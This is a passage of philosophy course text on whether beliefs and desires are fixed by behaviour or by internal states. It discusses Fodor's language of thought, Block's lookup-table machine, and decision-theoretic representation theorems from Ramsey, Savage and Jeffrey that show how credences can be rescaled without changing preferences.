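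Davidson was less troubled than Lewis by the possibility of more than one acceptable interpretation. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false one. Davidson thought that either interpretation was acceptable if we used it consistently. He compared the choice to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, and concluded that there are still facts about meaning, which we can describe in more than one way.

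The comparison works well for "Rome", but less well for beliefs. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and changing the scale never changes which of two days is hotter. Suppose the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain. The ordinary man has a credence of 0.6, and the man with half the odds has a credence of about 0.43. If we interpret Karl as the first, he thinks rain is more likely than not, and if we interpret him as the second, he thinks it is less likely than not. A simple formula converts one interpretation into the other, but that doesn't make them equivalent, just as directions for a walk can be converted into directions for its mirror image even though the two walks end in different places.

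Lewis would try to break a tie like this by adding a constraint that we would recognise as part of common sense. If any constraint were allowed, ties would be too easy to break. It is common sense that people who have lived with the same forecasts for years learn how far to trust them. But if Karl moved to the town last week, common sense doesn't seem to settle whether he should trust them completely or be a little sceptical. It might then be better to say that his credence in rain is indeterminate between 0.43 and 0.6. Lewis could accept this without giving up much, since he never thought that real people's credences were exact numbers.

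## The view that beliefs are internal states

Dennett described a realism stronger than his own, in which asking whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is like asking whether he has a virus. On this view, an observer can often make a good guess, but the answer depends on what is inside the person. A good enough science of the brain could correct the guess, even if the person kept quiet or lied.

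Realists about internal states hold that behaviour is only evidence for the beliefs and desires that cause it. On their view, if a man picks up an umbrella because he expects rain and wants to stay dry, he has that belief and desire because of what his brain represents, and those representations made him pick it up. A different interpretation could fit all his dispositions and still be false.

### Reasons as causes

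Realism fits the way we explain actions. Block points out that the same movements can be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. Suppose a man takes an umbrella to work. He expects rain and wants to stay dry, but he also borrowed the umbrella from a colleague and wants to return it. Either belief-desire pair would make it reasonable to take the umbrella, but he might take it only because he expects rain, and not think of his colleague until he reaches the office. Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action.

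If we avoid mentioning inner causes, we may be unable to identify the man's reason by asking what he would have done without it. Perhaps if he had expected a dry day, he would have paused at the umbrella stand, remembered his colleague and taken the umbrella anyway. And if he had owned the umbrella, he would have taken it because of the rain. He would have taken it if either reason had been missing, so we can't tell from these facts which one he acted on. We could ask him, but we would care about his answer because we would take it as a report of what moved him.

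Realism also makes sense of perfect pretence. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), discusses Hilary Putnam's "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. Someone who wanted overwhelmingly to seem in pain could also be disposed to behave exactly like a person in pain while feeling none. The president's flatterer would be similar if nothing would ever make her drop the pretence. Someone who identified belief with dispositions to act would have to say that she admired him. A realist can say that she thinks him a fool because she represents him as one.

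These arguments support the existence of inner causes but leave open most of what those causes are like. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, which Schlosser calls the causal basis of its fragility. He argues that even a behaviourist can accept that dispositions to act have causal bases inside the person. Internal-state realists also think that the inner causes of behaviour divide up roughly as our beliefs and desires do, and that each represents something. Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of how this could be true.

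### Fodor's language of thought

William of Ockham developed a theory of mental language in about 1323, and Fodor revived the idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that this language, Mentalese, has words that combine into sentences, whose meaning depends on what the words mean and how they fit together. The sentences are physical states of the brain and need not resemble English. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, notes that even animals that can't speak, such as chimpanzees, might think in such a language.

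Philosophers often write Mentalese in capitals. In Fodor's account, the umbrella man has an inner sentence, IT WILL RAIN, that plays the role of a belief. He reasons from it and relies on it when deciding what to do. Another inner sentence, I STAY DRY, plays the role of a desire, so he tends to do what he thinks will make it true. Philosophers say the first is in his "belief box" and the second in his "desire box", but the boxes stand for roles, not places in the brain. The same sentence can play either role. A gardener in a drought may have IT WILL RAIN in her desire box without having it in her belief box.

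More generally, a person believes that *p* if and only if some inner sentence means that *p* and plays the belief role in that person. Fodor added that thinking is a series of events in which such sentences cause one another. If the man has THE CLOUDS ARE DARK and IF THE CLOUDS ARE DARK, IT WILL RAIN in his belief box, they may together cause IT WILL RAIN to appear there. A computer can make a transition like this by responding to the shapes of symbols rather than their meanings. Fodor's theory therefore offers an explanation of how a physical process can also be reasoning.

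Fodor's main argument was that the best psychological theories already relied on such representations. The hypothesis also explains two features of thought that Rey mentions. Thought is productive, meaning that we can think any number of new thoughts, and systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. We should expect both if thoughts consist of parts that we can recombine. Some philosophers think inner representations are more like maps, but a map can't easily represent that either it will rain or the concert will start late. Many cognitive scientists think the mind uses several kinds of representation.

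Fodor applied his theory only to beliefs that are at work in someone's thinking. He did not think every belief needed its own inner sentence. For example, you presumably believed that there were no elephants on Jupiter before you read this, but you probably had no inner sentence about it.

Dennett objected with an example from computer chess. A programmer told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant that it should do this. The habit was a by-product of other calculations. Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules a system follows in using them. The program represents positions on the board, and it can follow a rule about its queen without representing the rule.

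This reply is consistent, but it leaves out some of our ordinary talk about belief. The programmer's remark is as useful for predicting the machine's play as many remarks about people's beliefs are for predicting their actions. Fodor has to say that it doesn't describe a belief of the kind his theory is about, even though the machine's opponent would use it just as they would use a remark about a person's beliefs.

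### Different inner sentences behind the same behaviour

Two chess programs could make the same move in every position even if only one of them contained and consulted the instruction GET THE QUEEN OUT EARLY. A programmer could find out which one by reading the code, but no one could tell from their games alone.

The same is true of the thermostat that might want 20 degrees, or might want 22 and read the temperature as two degrees too high. Suppose an engineer builds two devices, each of which stores a reading and a target and turns the boiler on when the reading is below the target. In the second device, both numbers are two degrees higher than in the first.

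| Actual temperature | First device: reading and target | Second device: reading and target | Boiler in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 and 20 | 21 and 22 | On |
| 20 | 20 and 20 | 22 and 22 | Off |
| 21 | 21 and 20 | 23 and 22 | Off |

We can tell the devices apart by opening them, though not by watching the boiler. A realist can hope for something similar with the man who thinks rain half as likely as the ordinary man does and minds getting wet twice as much. If the brain stores the strength of an expectation separately from the strength of a desire, examining a man's brain might show which of the two he is. Some apparent cases of indeterminacy would then turn out to be cases of underdetermination.

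Some inner differences are not differences in belief, however. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do, publish in our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work differently from ours. One species might store information in something like English and use complicated rules to reason with it. The other might translate it into an artificial language in which the rules are simpler. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians had no intelligence. A realist therefore has to distinguish differences in what people represent from differences in how they represent it.

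### Block's lookup table

Although Block rejected chauvinism about Martians, he argued that some kinds of inner process could never amount to thought. He was criticising attempts to define intelligence by behaviour, and by "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages with it and with a person couldn't tell which was which. Judges may be gullible, so Block considered a better criterion, that a thing is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. A paralysed person can have this capacity, and so can someone who pretends to be stupid. It is also hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

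Block's counterexample is a machine that does exactly this:

1. Consider every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are a huge number of them, but the number is finite.
2. Some of these series read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team with enough time could list them all, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
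3. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge says, so it meets the criterion.
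5. But all it does is look up strings of letters. In Block's view, it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

If the judge mentions that the sky is black, the machine may reply that he should take an umbrella. Somebody on the team thought of that reply, and of each of the machine's jokes; the machine has not inferred that rain is likely. Block compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, while the machine's programmers may all have died before the conversation starts.

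Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't sufficient for thought, and that it matters how a system produces its replies. His objection would hold even if nobody had written the replies. An identical machine that arose by cosmic accident would be just as mindless, because its processing would be just as simple. The argument also doesn't depend on limiting the conversation to an hour, since a longer list would cover a longer conversation, and no human could keep talking for five hundred years.

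The argument also extends beyond conversation. An intelligent creature could have eyes that work like film cameras and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If each picture has a fixed number of dots, there are only finitely many possible pictures, and so only finitely many series of them in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle list every such series and store a suitable movement for each, producing a robot that acted like an intelligent creature in every situation.

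Block claims only to have found one kind of processing that isn't thought, and admits that he can't say exactly what richer kind thought requires. His machine gives no reason to think that beliefs are inner sentences, or even that each belief is a separate state. It also bears only on whether something thinks at all, not on which of two belief-desire pairs a real thinker has.

### A body controlled from Mars

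Christopher Peacocke described a case in 1983 directly about belief and desire, which Byrne discusses in a long footnote. A computer on Mars controls a brainless human body by radio. The computer contains an enormous but finite list of what a typical human would do, given each possible past and each possible present stimulation. The body therefore behaves just like a person in any circumstances. Peacocke thought it had no beliefs or desires and was only a Martian marionette.

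In Stich's story about puppets, a Martian decides what each puppet will do, so Dennett could count the Martian and a puppet together as one believer. Peacocke's body and computer, even when counted together, contain only a list and nothing that makes decisions.

The body will pick up an umbrella under dark clouds and leave it behind in sunshine. It will bet on rain, and grumble if it gets wet. It passes every behavioural test for expecting rain and wanting to stay dry. If Peacocke is right, even a complete set of human dispositions isn't enough for having a belief or desire. Block's typing machine alone doesn't show this, because it can only hold a conversation.

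Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. He suspects that the distance to Mars and the Martians' evil intentions influence our judgement when they should not. If we shrank the computer and put it inside the body's skull, we ought to say the same about the body's mind as before. This correction is useful because a body with a computer in its head looks much less like a puppet. But the computer would still only be looking up its responses, as Block's machine does.

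Byrne also shows how an interpretationist could accept Peacocke's verdict. We could tell the ideal interpreter that a computer of this kind was in control, since that is a physical fact, and she could then conclude that the body had no beliefs. Both examples count against the view that behaviour is enough by itself, but not against a criterion that combines behaviour with a condition on what produces it.

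### Could such a machine exist?

Block's own figures suggest that his machine could never exist. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Even if the machine stored only one reply to each thing the judge might say, the judge would still supply fifty of the sentences, which leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations to store. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

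Dennett based one of his main arguments on combinatorial explosion, in which making a system recognise ten per cent more words, or respond to ten per cent more inputs, may increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Yet the brain, which is finite, compact and fast, can keep learning new words and theories. Dennett inferred that it must use compact principles for building representations, and the only such system that we know of is human language. He therefore expected some version of Fodor's language of thought hypothesis to be true. Combinatorial explosion also meant that nothing could pass his behavioural test by using a lookup table.

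In 1978 Dennett suggested amending the criterion that Block had criticised, so that a system must give sensible replies without an exponential explosion in the amount of searching. Block answered that this conceded his point, because the new condition was about inner processing. He also imagined a computer that calculated the path of every particle in your body and made a robot move as you would. The computer could simulate another year by solving the same equations again, so it need not involve an explosion, but Block doubted that it would be thinking. This example is weaker than the lookup table, because a detailed simulation of a brain would have states that affected one another much as your brain's states do, and Block says he has no space to argue for his verdict.

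By the time of *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) saw no reason why a theory of belief should cover every case that a philosopher can describe without contradiction. He compares such cases to an object that attracts iron but lacks the internal alignment of a magnet. He thinks physicists would have more urgent problems than what to call it, because their theory depends on attraction and alignment going together. Similarly, he agrees that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, and says that if one seemed to, his whole theory of mind would be in trouble.

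Physicists have faced a case rather like Dennett's. A copper coil carrying a current attracts iron, although the copper has no aligned domains like those in a bar magnet. Physicists decided to call the coil an electromagnet because they found that its attraction is explained by the same kind of field that a bar magnet produces.

Dennett's reply is good enough if we only want to know who has beliefs. We will never meet a lookup table that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, so Block's machine is no reason to doubt that our neighbours think. But Dennett had also claimed that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Two properties can be different even if they always occur together. Perhaps every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart isn't the same thing as having kidneys, because we can imagine an animal with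 only one of them, even if it couldn't survive. Block adds that if thinking and sensible conversation always go together, something presumably explains why. If the explanation is that sensible speakers all have a certain kind of inner organisation, that organisation is a better candidate for what thinking is.

Impossibility in practice is therefore not a defence of the claim that belief is only a pattern of behaviour. Dennett could give up that claim without losing much, by saying that a believer is a system that is predictable from the intentional stance and doesn't work by looking up its responses. This is close to what he proposed in 1978, and it fits his remark about sawdust.

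Dennett also replied that looking things up need not be mindless. A navigator at sea uses astronomical calculations already worked out in a book of tables. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty replies and memorising them for later, the wit would still have been his. A successful lookup table would likewise show that somebody intelligent had been at work, even if we couldn't tell who.

This may be right about intelligence, but it doesn't help with belief. Suppose the body controlled from Mars sees a black sky this morning and picks up an umbrella. Whoever compiled its list years ago may have worked out that a person who saw such a sky would expect rain, but they don't believe that it will rain this morning, because they know nothing about this morning. If the body doesn't believe it either, nobody does, even though the body is behaving exactly like someone who believes it.

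### Dennett's two patterns

Even if some inner processes can't produce beliefs, there need not be a separate inner state for each belief. Dennett accuses some realists of treating two empirical claims as one. The first, which he regards as established beyond serious doubt, is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in people's behaviour. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it, with a separate working part for each belief. He thinks the second claim may well be true, but that someone can doubt it without doubting that people have beliefs. Similarly, the fact that geese often fly in a V doesn't show that any goose has a plan of a V in its head.

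Dennett gives the example of Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who recognise faces by different methods. One checks a list of features and the other responds to the face as a whole. If both methods succeeded and failed on exactly the same faces, Dennett would call the difference physiological and attribute the same beliefs to both men. This agrees with what Block says about Martians, but Dennett and Block disagree about Block's table, where the inner difference is much larger.

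Pautz (2021) defends a similar conclusion against Robert Williams, who holds that a creature has beliefs only if a distinct inner state corresponds to each of them. Williams gives the example of a robot that has no experiences and works by a giant lookup table. He says it lacks beliefs because it fails this condition. Pautz asks you to imagine being an early human who meets the condition. Your twin has the same experiences and dispositions, but they depend on a network that we can't divide into separate states matching yours. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there. Pautz adds that if your brain switched between the two arrangements every hour, you wouldn't notice.

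Failing to notice a loss of beliefs proves little, because someone who lost all his beliefs couldn't believe that he had lost them. Pautz's judgement about the tomato is plausible in its own right, but it doesn't support a purely behavioural criterion, because he stipulates that the twins have the same experiences. If experience matters to belief, we can deny that the robot has beliefs without requiring a separate inner state for each belief.

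The two-patterns reply has a problem. If neither the umbrella man's expectation of rain nor his wish to return the umbrella corresponds to a separate state, we can still say that he had both reasons and predict that he will take the umbrella. But there may be no fact about which reason he acted on. Fodor's theory gives a straightforward answer, which is one of the best reasons to hope that it is true.

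### What gives an inner sentence its content

Suppose scientists find that two inner sentences together made the umbrella man take the umbrella. They still have to find out what the sentences mean. Fodor's account explains belief partly in terms of what an inner sentence means, so a realist needs a further theory of meaning. Without one, we could ask the same questions about the sentences that we asked about the man. The first might mean that it will rain and the second that he stays dry, or they might mean that it will be sunny and that he stays in the shade.

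Pautz describes the same problem in an early human called Sally, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Two inner sentences link what she sees to what she does. We could interpret them as meaning that a tomato is there and that she will eat a tomato, or that a chunk of mud is there and that she will eat a chunk of mud. Her action makes sense on either interpretation.

The obvious reply is that a tomato caused the first sentence and mud did not. But inner sentences can also have misleading causes. A lawn sprinkler spraying the window may cause IT IS RAINING in someone indoors, and we want to say that he is mistaken, not that the sentence means "it is raining or a sprinkler is on". Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence. On his account, the sentence is about rain because sprinklers' power to cause it depends on rain's power to cause it, and not the reverse. Sprinklers wouldn't mislead anyone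 who didn't already respond to rain in this way, but rain would cause the sentence even if sprinklers never did.

A standard objection is that rain affects the man only through something else, such as the sound of drops on the window. If that sound no longer caused the sentence, neither rain nor sprinklers could cause it by that route. We might then have to say that the sentence means "there is a pattering noise". Fodor can reply that the man can also learn about rain in other ways, such as seeing it or reading about it, and that rain is what these ways have in common. This reply is reasonable, but it requires us to consider much more than the cause of one inner event, as Dennett did when he gave the thermostat more senses.

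Williams does not rely on causes alone to fix the contents of beliefs and desires. He uses causes and biological function to fix what Sally perceives and what movements she decides to make, then assigns her inner sentences whatever contents make her most rational overall. Someone who sees a ripe tomato has good reason to believe that a tomato is there and no reason to believe that mud is, so this method selects the tomato interpretation. This is a sensible way to exclude the mud interpretation, but it applies to inner sentences the kind of rule that Lewis applied to Karl. Although Williams is a realist about the sentences, what they mean still depends on the best interpretation of the whole person.

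Looking inside the thermostats doesn't solve the problem either. The second device stores 21 when the room is at 19 degrees, so we might say it thinks the room is at 21 and wants 22. But perhaps its designer used a scale on which every number is two higher than on ours. Then 21 means 19 degrees and the target of 22 means 20, so the device is as accurate as the first one and wants the same temperature. To decide between these readings, we have to find out what the designer intended or how the device uses the numbers elsewhere. Dennett held that an inner feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system.

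If role settles content, however, the particular inner words may matter less than realists suppose. Pautz imagines that your inner words RED and GREEN swap places throughout your mind for ten seconds. Your experiences stay the same, and so does what you are disposed to say and do. If each word keeps its usual meaning, you have wildly false beliefs during those ten seconds about what colours things appear to be. Pautz thinks your beliefs clearly stay the same. A realist can agree by saying that the words exchange meanings along with their roles. But then a scientist who had identified your word for red the day before would misread your beliefs during the swap, unless she knew what roles the words had at the time.

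Inner sentences would still narrow the range of possible interpretations. Suppose the same inner word is active when the man takes his umbrella and when he brings in the washing. An interpreter should normally give it the same meaning both times. Someone working only from behaviour could explain the umbrella by a love of shade and the washing by a fear of thieves, but this would be much harder to defend if both actions came from one inner sentence. Reinterpretations that change the meanings of many words together are harder to rule out this way.

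The strengths of beliefs raise the same difficulty. Suppose scientists find a brain signal that gets stronger as the man grows more confident of rain. On a morning when the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance, they can measure the signal exactly, but they can't determine from the measurement alone whether it stands for a credence of 0.6 or 0.43. They also need to know which bets he would accept at that level of the signal, or to assume that he trusts the forecast.

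## What a complete record of choices determines in decision theory

A scientist who could measure how strongly a man's brain registers the prospect of rain would still need to know which bets he would accept. Suppose we know what he would choose from any possible set of options, including bets. Decision theorists have proved several theorems about how much such a record determines. The best-known theorems yield exactly one set of credences, but only on an assumption about desire that the record can't confirm.

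A choice does not always reveal a preference. A man who takes an apple and leaves a banana may prefer apples, but he may also have picked at random, or think the banana is made of wax. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore distinguishes what people would choose from how they rank the options given what they now believe. Offering someone a choice can also change his beliefs, if only because he then believes he has that choice. To make the strongest case for the theorems, we can suppose that the record avoids these problems and lists the umbrella man's present preferences between any two options.

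### Ramsey's method

If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, we could give the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded that utilities represent only the order of a person's preferences. If they were right, it would make no sense to tell people to maximise expected utility, because which act has the highest expected utility depends on the size of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities.

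Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that preferences between gambles reveal the gaps as well. If the man is indifferent between a certain cup of coffee and an even chance of tea or milk, coffee must lie exactly halfway between the other two. The first set of numbers then fits his preferences and the second doesn't. But we need to know that he thinks the chance is even, so Ramsey had to find credences and utilities together:

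1. Find something the man doesn't care about either way, such as whether the number of stars is even. Ask whether he would rather have tea if it is even and milk if it is odd, or the reverse. If he prefers tea to milk but is indifferent between these gambles, his credence that the number is even must be 1/2.
2. Set the utility of milk at 0 and of tea at 1. Any drink he likes exactly as much as one of those gambles has a utility of 1/2. A drink he likes as much as an even gamble between that one and milk has a utility of 1/4, and so on.
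3. Now offer him tea if it rains and milk if it doesn't, and find the drink he likes exactly as much as this gamble. The gamble's expected utility is his credence in rain multiplied by 1, plus his credence in dry weather multiplied by 0. If the matching drink has a utility of 0.8, his credence in rain is 0.8.

Ramsey listed eight conditions on preferences and proved a representation theorem, which states that if a person's preferences meet the conditions, there are credences and utilities for which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Only one set of credences fits the preferences, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature. Some conditions of this kind are plausible demands on a rational person, for example that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should prefer tea to milk. Others are there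 to make the method work, such as the condition that there be a drink the person values exactly halfway between milk and tea, and a person can fail to meet these without being irrational.

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 is better known. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call his system a paradigm for deriving rational probabilities from preferences. Savage treated an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, has one consequence if it rains and another if it stays dry. He assumed that people have preferences among all such rules, including "constant acts", which produce the same consequence whatever happens. A person's ranking of constant acts shows how he ranks the consequences, and his preferences among bets show which states he thinks more likely.

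Both methods assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose instead that every drink is worth twice as much to the man on a wet day, so that tea is worth 2 rather than 1. If his credence in rain is 2/3, the gamble in the third step is worth 4/3 to him. A drink he is sure to get, rated 0.8 on Ramsey's scale, is worth 1.6 in the rain and 0.8 otherwise, which also averages 4/3. He is therefore indifferent between them, and we would conclude that his credence was 0.8. He is like the man who gives rain half the usual odds and minds getting wet twice as much, except that everything matters twice as much to him in the rain, so his bets don't reveal his actual credence.

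### Rescaling the umbrella table

The original umbrella man gave rain a credence of 0.8. We can replace this with 0.2, multiply all his utilities in rain by 4 and divide all those in dry weather by 4.

| | Rain (credence 0.2) | Dry (credence 0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Leave it | −40 | 0 | −8 |

The expected utilities are the same as before, but this man thinks the day will probably be dry and takes the umbrella because he dreads getting soaked.

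The same trick works for any number of states and acts. Let *p*(*s*) be the first man's credence in a state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) the utility he gets from an act *a* in that state. Choose any other credences *q* that give some credence to every state to which *p* does. Then give the second man the utilities

*v*(*a*, *s*) = *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*) / *q*(*s*).

Multiplying both sides by *q*(*s*) shows that credence times utility is the same for both men in every state. Each act therefore has the same expected utility for both men, so they have the same preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the proof and points out that *p* and *q* need not even agree about which of two events is more likely. In the umbrella case, the second man's credence in rain could be any number strictly between 0 and 1. If it were one in a thousand, he would have to assign getting soaked a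 utility of −8,000.

Under the general rule, bets on rain do not separate the two men. Suppose that winning £5 is worth 1 to the ordinary man in any weather. He gives rain a probability of 0.8, so a bet that pays £5 if it rains is worth 0.8 to him, one that pays £5 if it stays dry is worth 0.2, and he bets on rain. The second man gives rain a probability of 0.2. If the money were also worth 1 to him in any weather, he would bet on a dry day, and we could tell the two men apart. But under the general rule the money is worth 4 to him in rain and 0.25 in dry weather. The bet on rain is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to him and the bet on a dry day is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so he also bets on rain, even though he thinks he will probably lose.

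Asking him whether he expects rain may not help, because he may care four times as much about having told the truth on wet days, and a quarter as much on dry days. If so, he does best by predicting rain.

A prize can reasonably be worth more in one state than in another, though a factor of sixteen between wet and dry days is absurd. Five pounds towards a taxi, for example, is more welcome in the rain. The economist Robert Aumann gave a more serious example in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man who loves his wife learns that she needs an operation and may well not survive it. He might prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss, even if he thinks her chances are no better than even, because money would mean little to him if she died.

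One answer is to describe the consequences more fully. If "£5 with my wife alive" and "£5 with my wife dead" are different consequences, each can have a fixed value. But Savage's method also requires the man to have preferences about constant acts, and one of these gives him £5 and a living wife even in the state in which she dies. Savage replied that he could imagine her dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health. It is hard to see what choice would reveal a preference about that. Fuller descriptions can therefore stop a consequence's value from varying with the state, but the method then needs acts that nobody could perform.

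Savage's conditions exclude some kinds of variation. If a man prefers tea to milk in the rain, he must also prefer it in dry weather, though the preference may be stronger or weaker. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that the assumption that constant acts are equally valuable in every state has no behavioural content, since it doesn't follow from the conditions on preference. Infinitely many sets of credences fit the same preferences. Even if a person really has credences that we could measure as probabilities, nobody could test whether they are the ones in Savage's model.

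Some economists have tried to recover a single set of beliefs and desires by collecting more than preferences among ordinary acts. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two such systems. One begins with an arbitrary auxiliary probability and doesn't guarantee a unique answer, while a more elaborate one does. An imaginary machine that makes it rain with a chance we announce beforehand shows how such extra information might help. The ordinary man would take his umbrella if the chance were above 1 in 6, and the rescaled man if it were above 1 in 81, so at 10 per cent only the rescaled man would take it. This test works only if both men believe the announcement, so it relies on an assumption about belief instead of one about desire.

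### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis and Davidson both favoured, doesn't use constant acts. It assigns both credences and utilities to propositions, and Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability. We can think of this as how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If a proposition could be true in several ways, its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. As before, a trivial truth, or tautology, has a desirability of 0.

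Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory. Its conditions on preference are weaker than Savage's, and so is the result. If credences *P* and desirabilities *des* fit a person's preferences, so do

*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*)(1 + *c* *des*(*X*)) and *des*′(*X*) = *des*(*X*) / (1 + *c* *des*(*X*)),

where *c* is any number that keeps 1 + *c* *des*(*X*) positive for every proposition. For example, suppose a man is planning a picnic and *c* is 0.5.

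| | Sunny | Dull | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Desirability | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 + 0.5 × desirability | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New credence | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| New desirability | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

The new credences still add up to 1, and the average desirability is still 0. On the first interpretation, he thinks a dull day is more likely than a sunny one. On the second, he thinks a sunny day is more likely, but he would enjoy it less and mind rain twice as much.

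His preferences are the same on both interpretations. The news that it won't be wet has a desirability of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, on the first and 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35, on the second. The news that it won't be sunny has a desirability of about −0.43 on the first and −0.55 on the second. On both, the order from best to worst is sunny, not wet, dull, not sunny, wet. The two interpretations must rank all propositions in the same order, because *des*′ always rises when *des* does. Offering him bets makes no difference, because "it will be sunny and I'll win £5" is another proposition, so the formula applies to it too.

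Jeffrey's theory restricts credences more than the general rule for Savage's states, which lets a credence take almost any value. In the picnic example, *c* has to lie strictly between −1 and 1, so the credence in sunshine can't reach 0.6. The more extreme the person's likes and dislikes, the narrower the range for *c*. If there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for him, *c* could only be 0 and his credences would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that a person must have desires of unlimited strength to have beliefs. Such desires also cause problems elsewhere in decision theory, since a person who had them might pay any finite price for a suitably designed gamble.

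### A trilemma for the interpretationist

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use these results to argue against the claim that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about someone could work out what that person believes and wants. To support the claim, a representation theorem must select the right credences, apply to ordinary people, and start from information the interpreter could have before knowing any of the person's attitudes. They argue that every existing theorem fails at least one of these requirements, and they call the three kinds of failure underdetermination, inapplicability and inaccessibility, respectively.

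In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences can leave her beliefs underdetermined. In one example, Karla considers two propositions. The first is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career, and the second is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. It seems that there could easily be a fact about which she thinks more likely, but the example is meant to show that her preferences can't settle it.

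This is true only if she finds one of them more desirable than the other. If she doesn't care where it snows, 1 + *c* *des*(*X*) is the same for both propositions, so the formula multiplies both credences by the same number and can't reverse their order. But if she lives in London and likes snow, the London proposition might have a credence of 0.10 and a desirability of 3, and the Copenhagen one a credence of 0.12 and a desirability of 2. If *c* is 0.5 and nothing has a desirability of −2 or lower for her, the new credences are 0.25 and 0.24, so the order changes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson go too far in saying that an interpreter can't compare the likelihood of any two propositions of this kind, because preferences do fix the comparison when the propositions are equally desirable. But people also compare how likely good and bad things are, and their preferences can fail to fix those comparisons.

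The formula also creates a problem for Davidson's interpreter, who needs to know which sentences Karla holds true before using the principle of charity to assign them meanings. If holding a sentence true means having a credence in it above some threshold, the formula can change which sentences Karla holds true. In the picnic example, her credence that it won't be wet is 0.70 on one interpretation and 0.85 on the other, so with a threshold of 0.8 she holds it true only on the second.

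#### Stronger conditions on preference

If we grant that prizes keep their value, Savage's theorem avoids underdetermination by requiring much more of people's preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that nobody comes close to meeting these requirements. Suppose Karla thinks there is some chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone. She would need preferences about a constant act, one with the same consequence for her whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Gaifman and Liu showed that Savage's method needs only two constant acts, which is a great improvement, but even two are too many if each must have the same result in both of those states.

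People also violate the less exotic conditions. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 82 per cent of participants preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble offering a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × *u*(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × *u*(2,500), and the second requires it to be less. No utilities fit both, so a person with both preferences is not maximising expected utility at the stated odds. We can still understand that person, because most of us would pay something to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing when we could have been certain of 2,400.

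An interpreter could try to restore consistency by counting "nothing, when I could have had 2,400" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". The course text includes an exercise from the philosopher John Broome about a man called Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences appear circular, but they aren't if staying at home out of cowardice is a different outcome from staying at home to avoid Rome. We know that these outcomes differ for Maurice only because we know what he thinks about cowardice.

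The problem of inaccessibility arises because a theorist defines Savage's states and consequences, and, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, the person may divide up the possibilities differently. An interpreter who knows only how Maurice's body moves can't tell whether he has inconsistent preferences or consistent preferences about more finely described outcomes.

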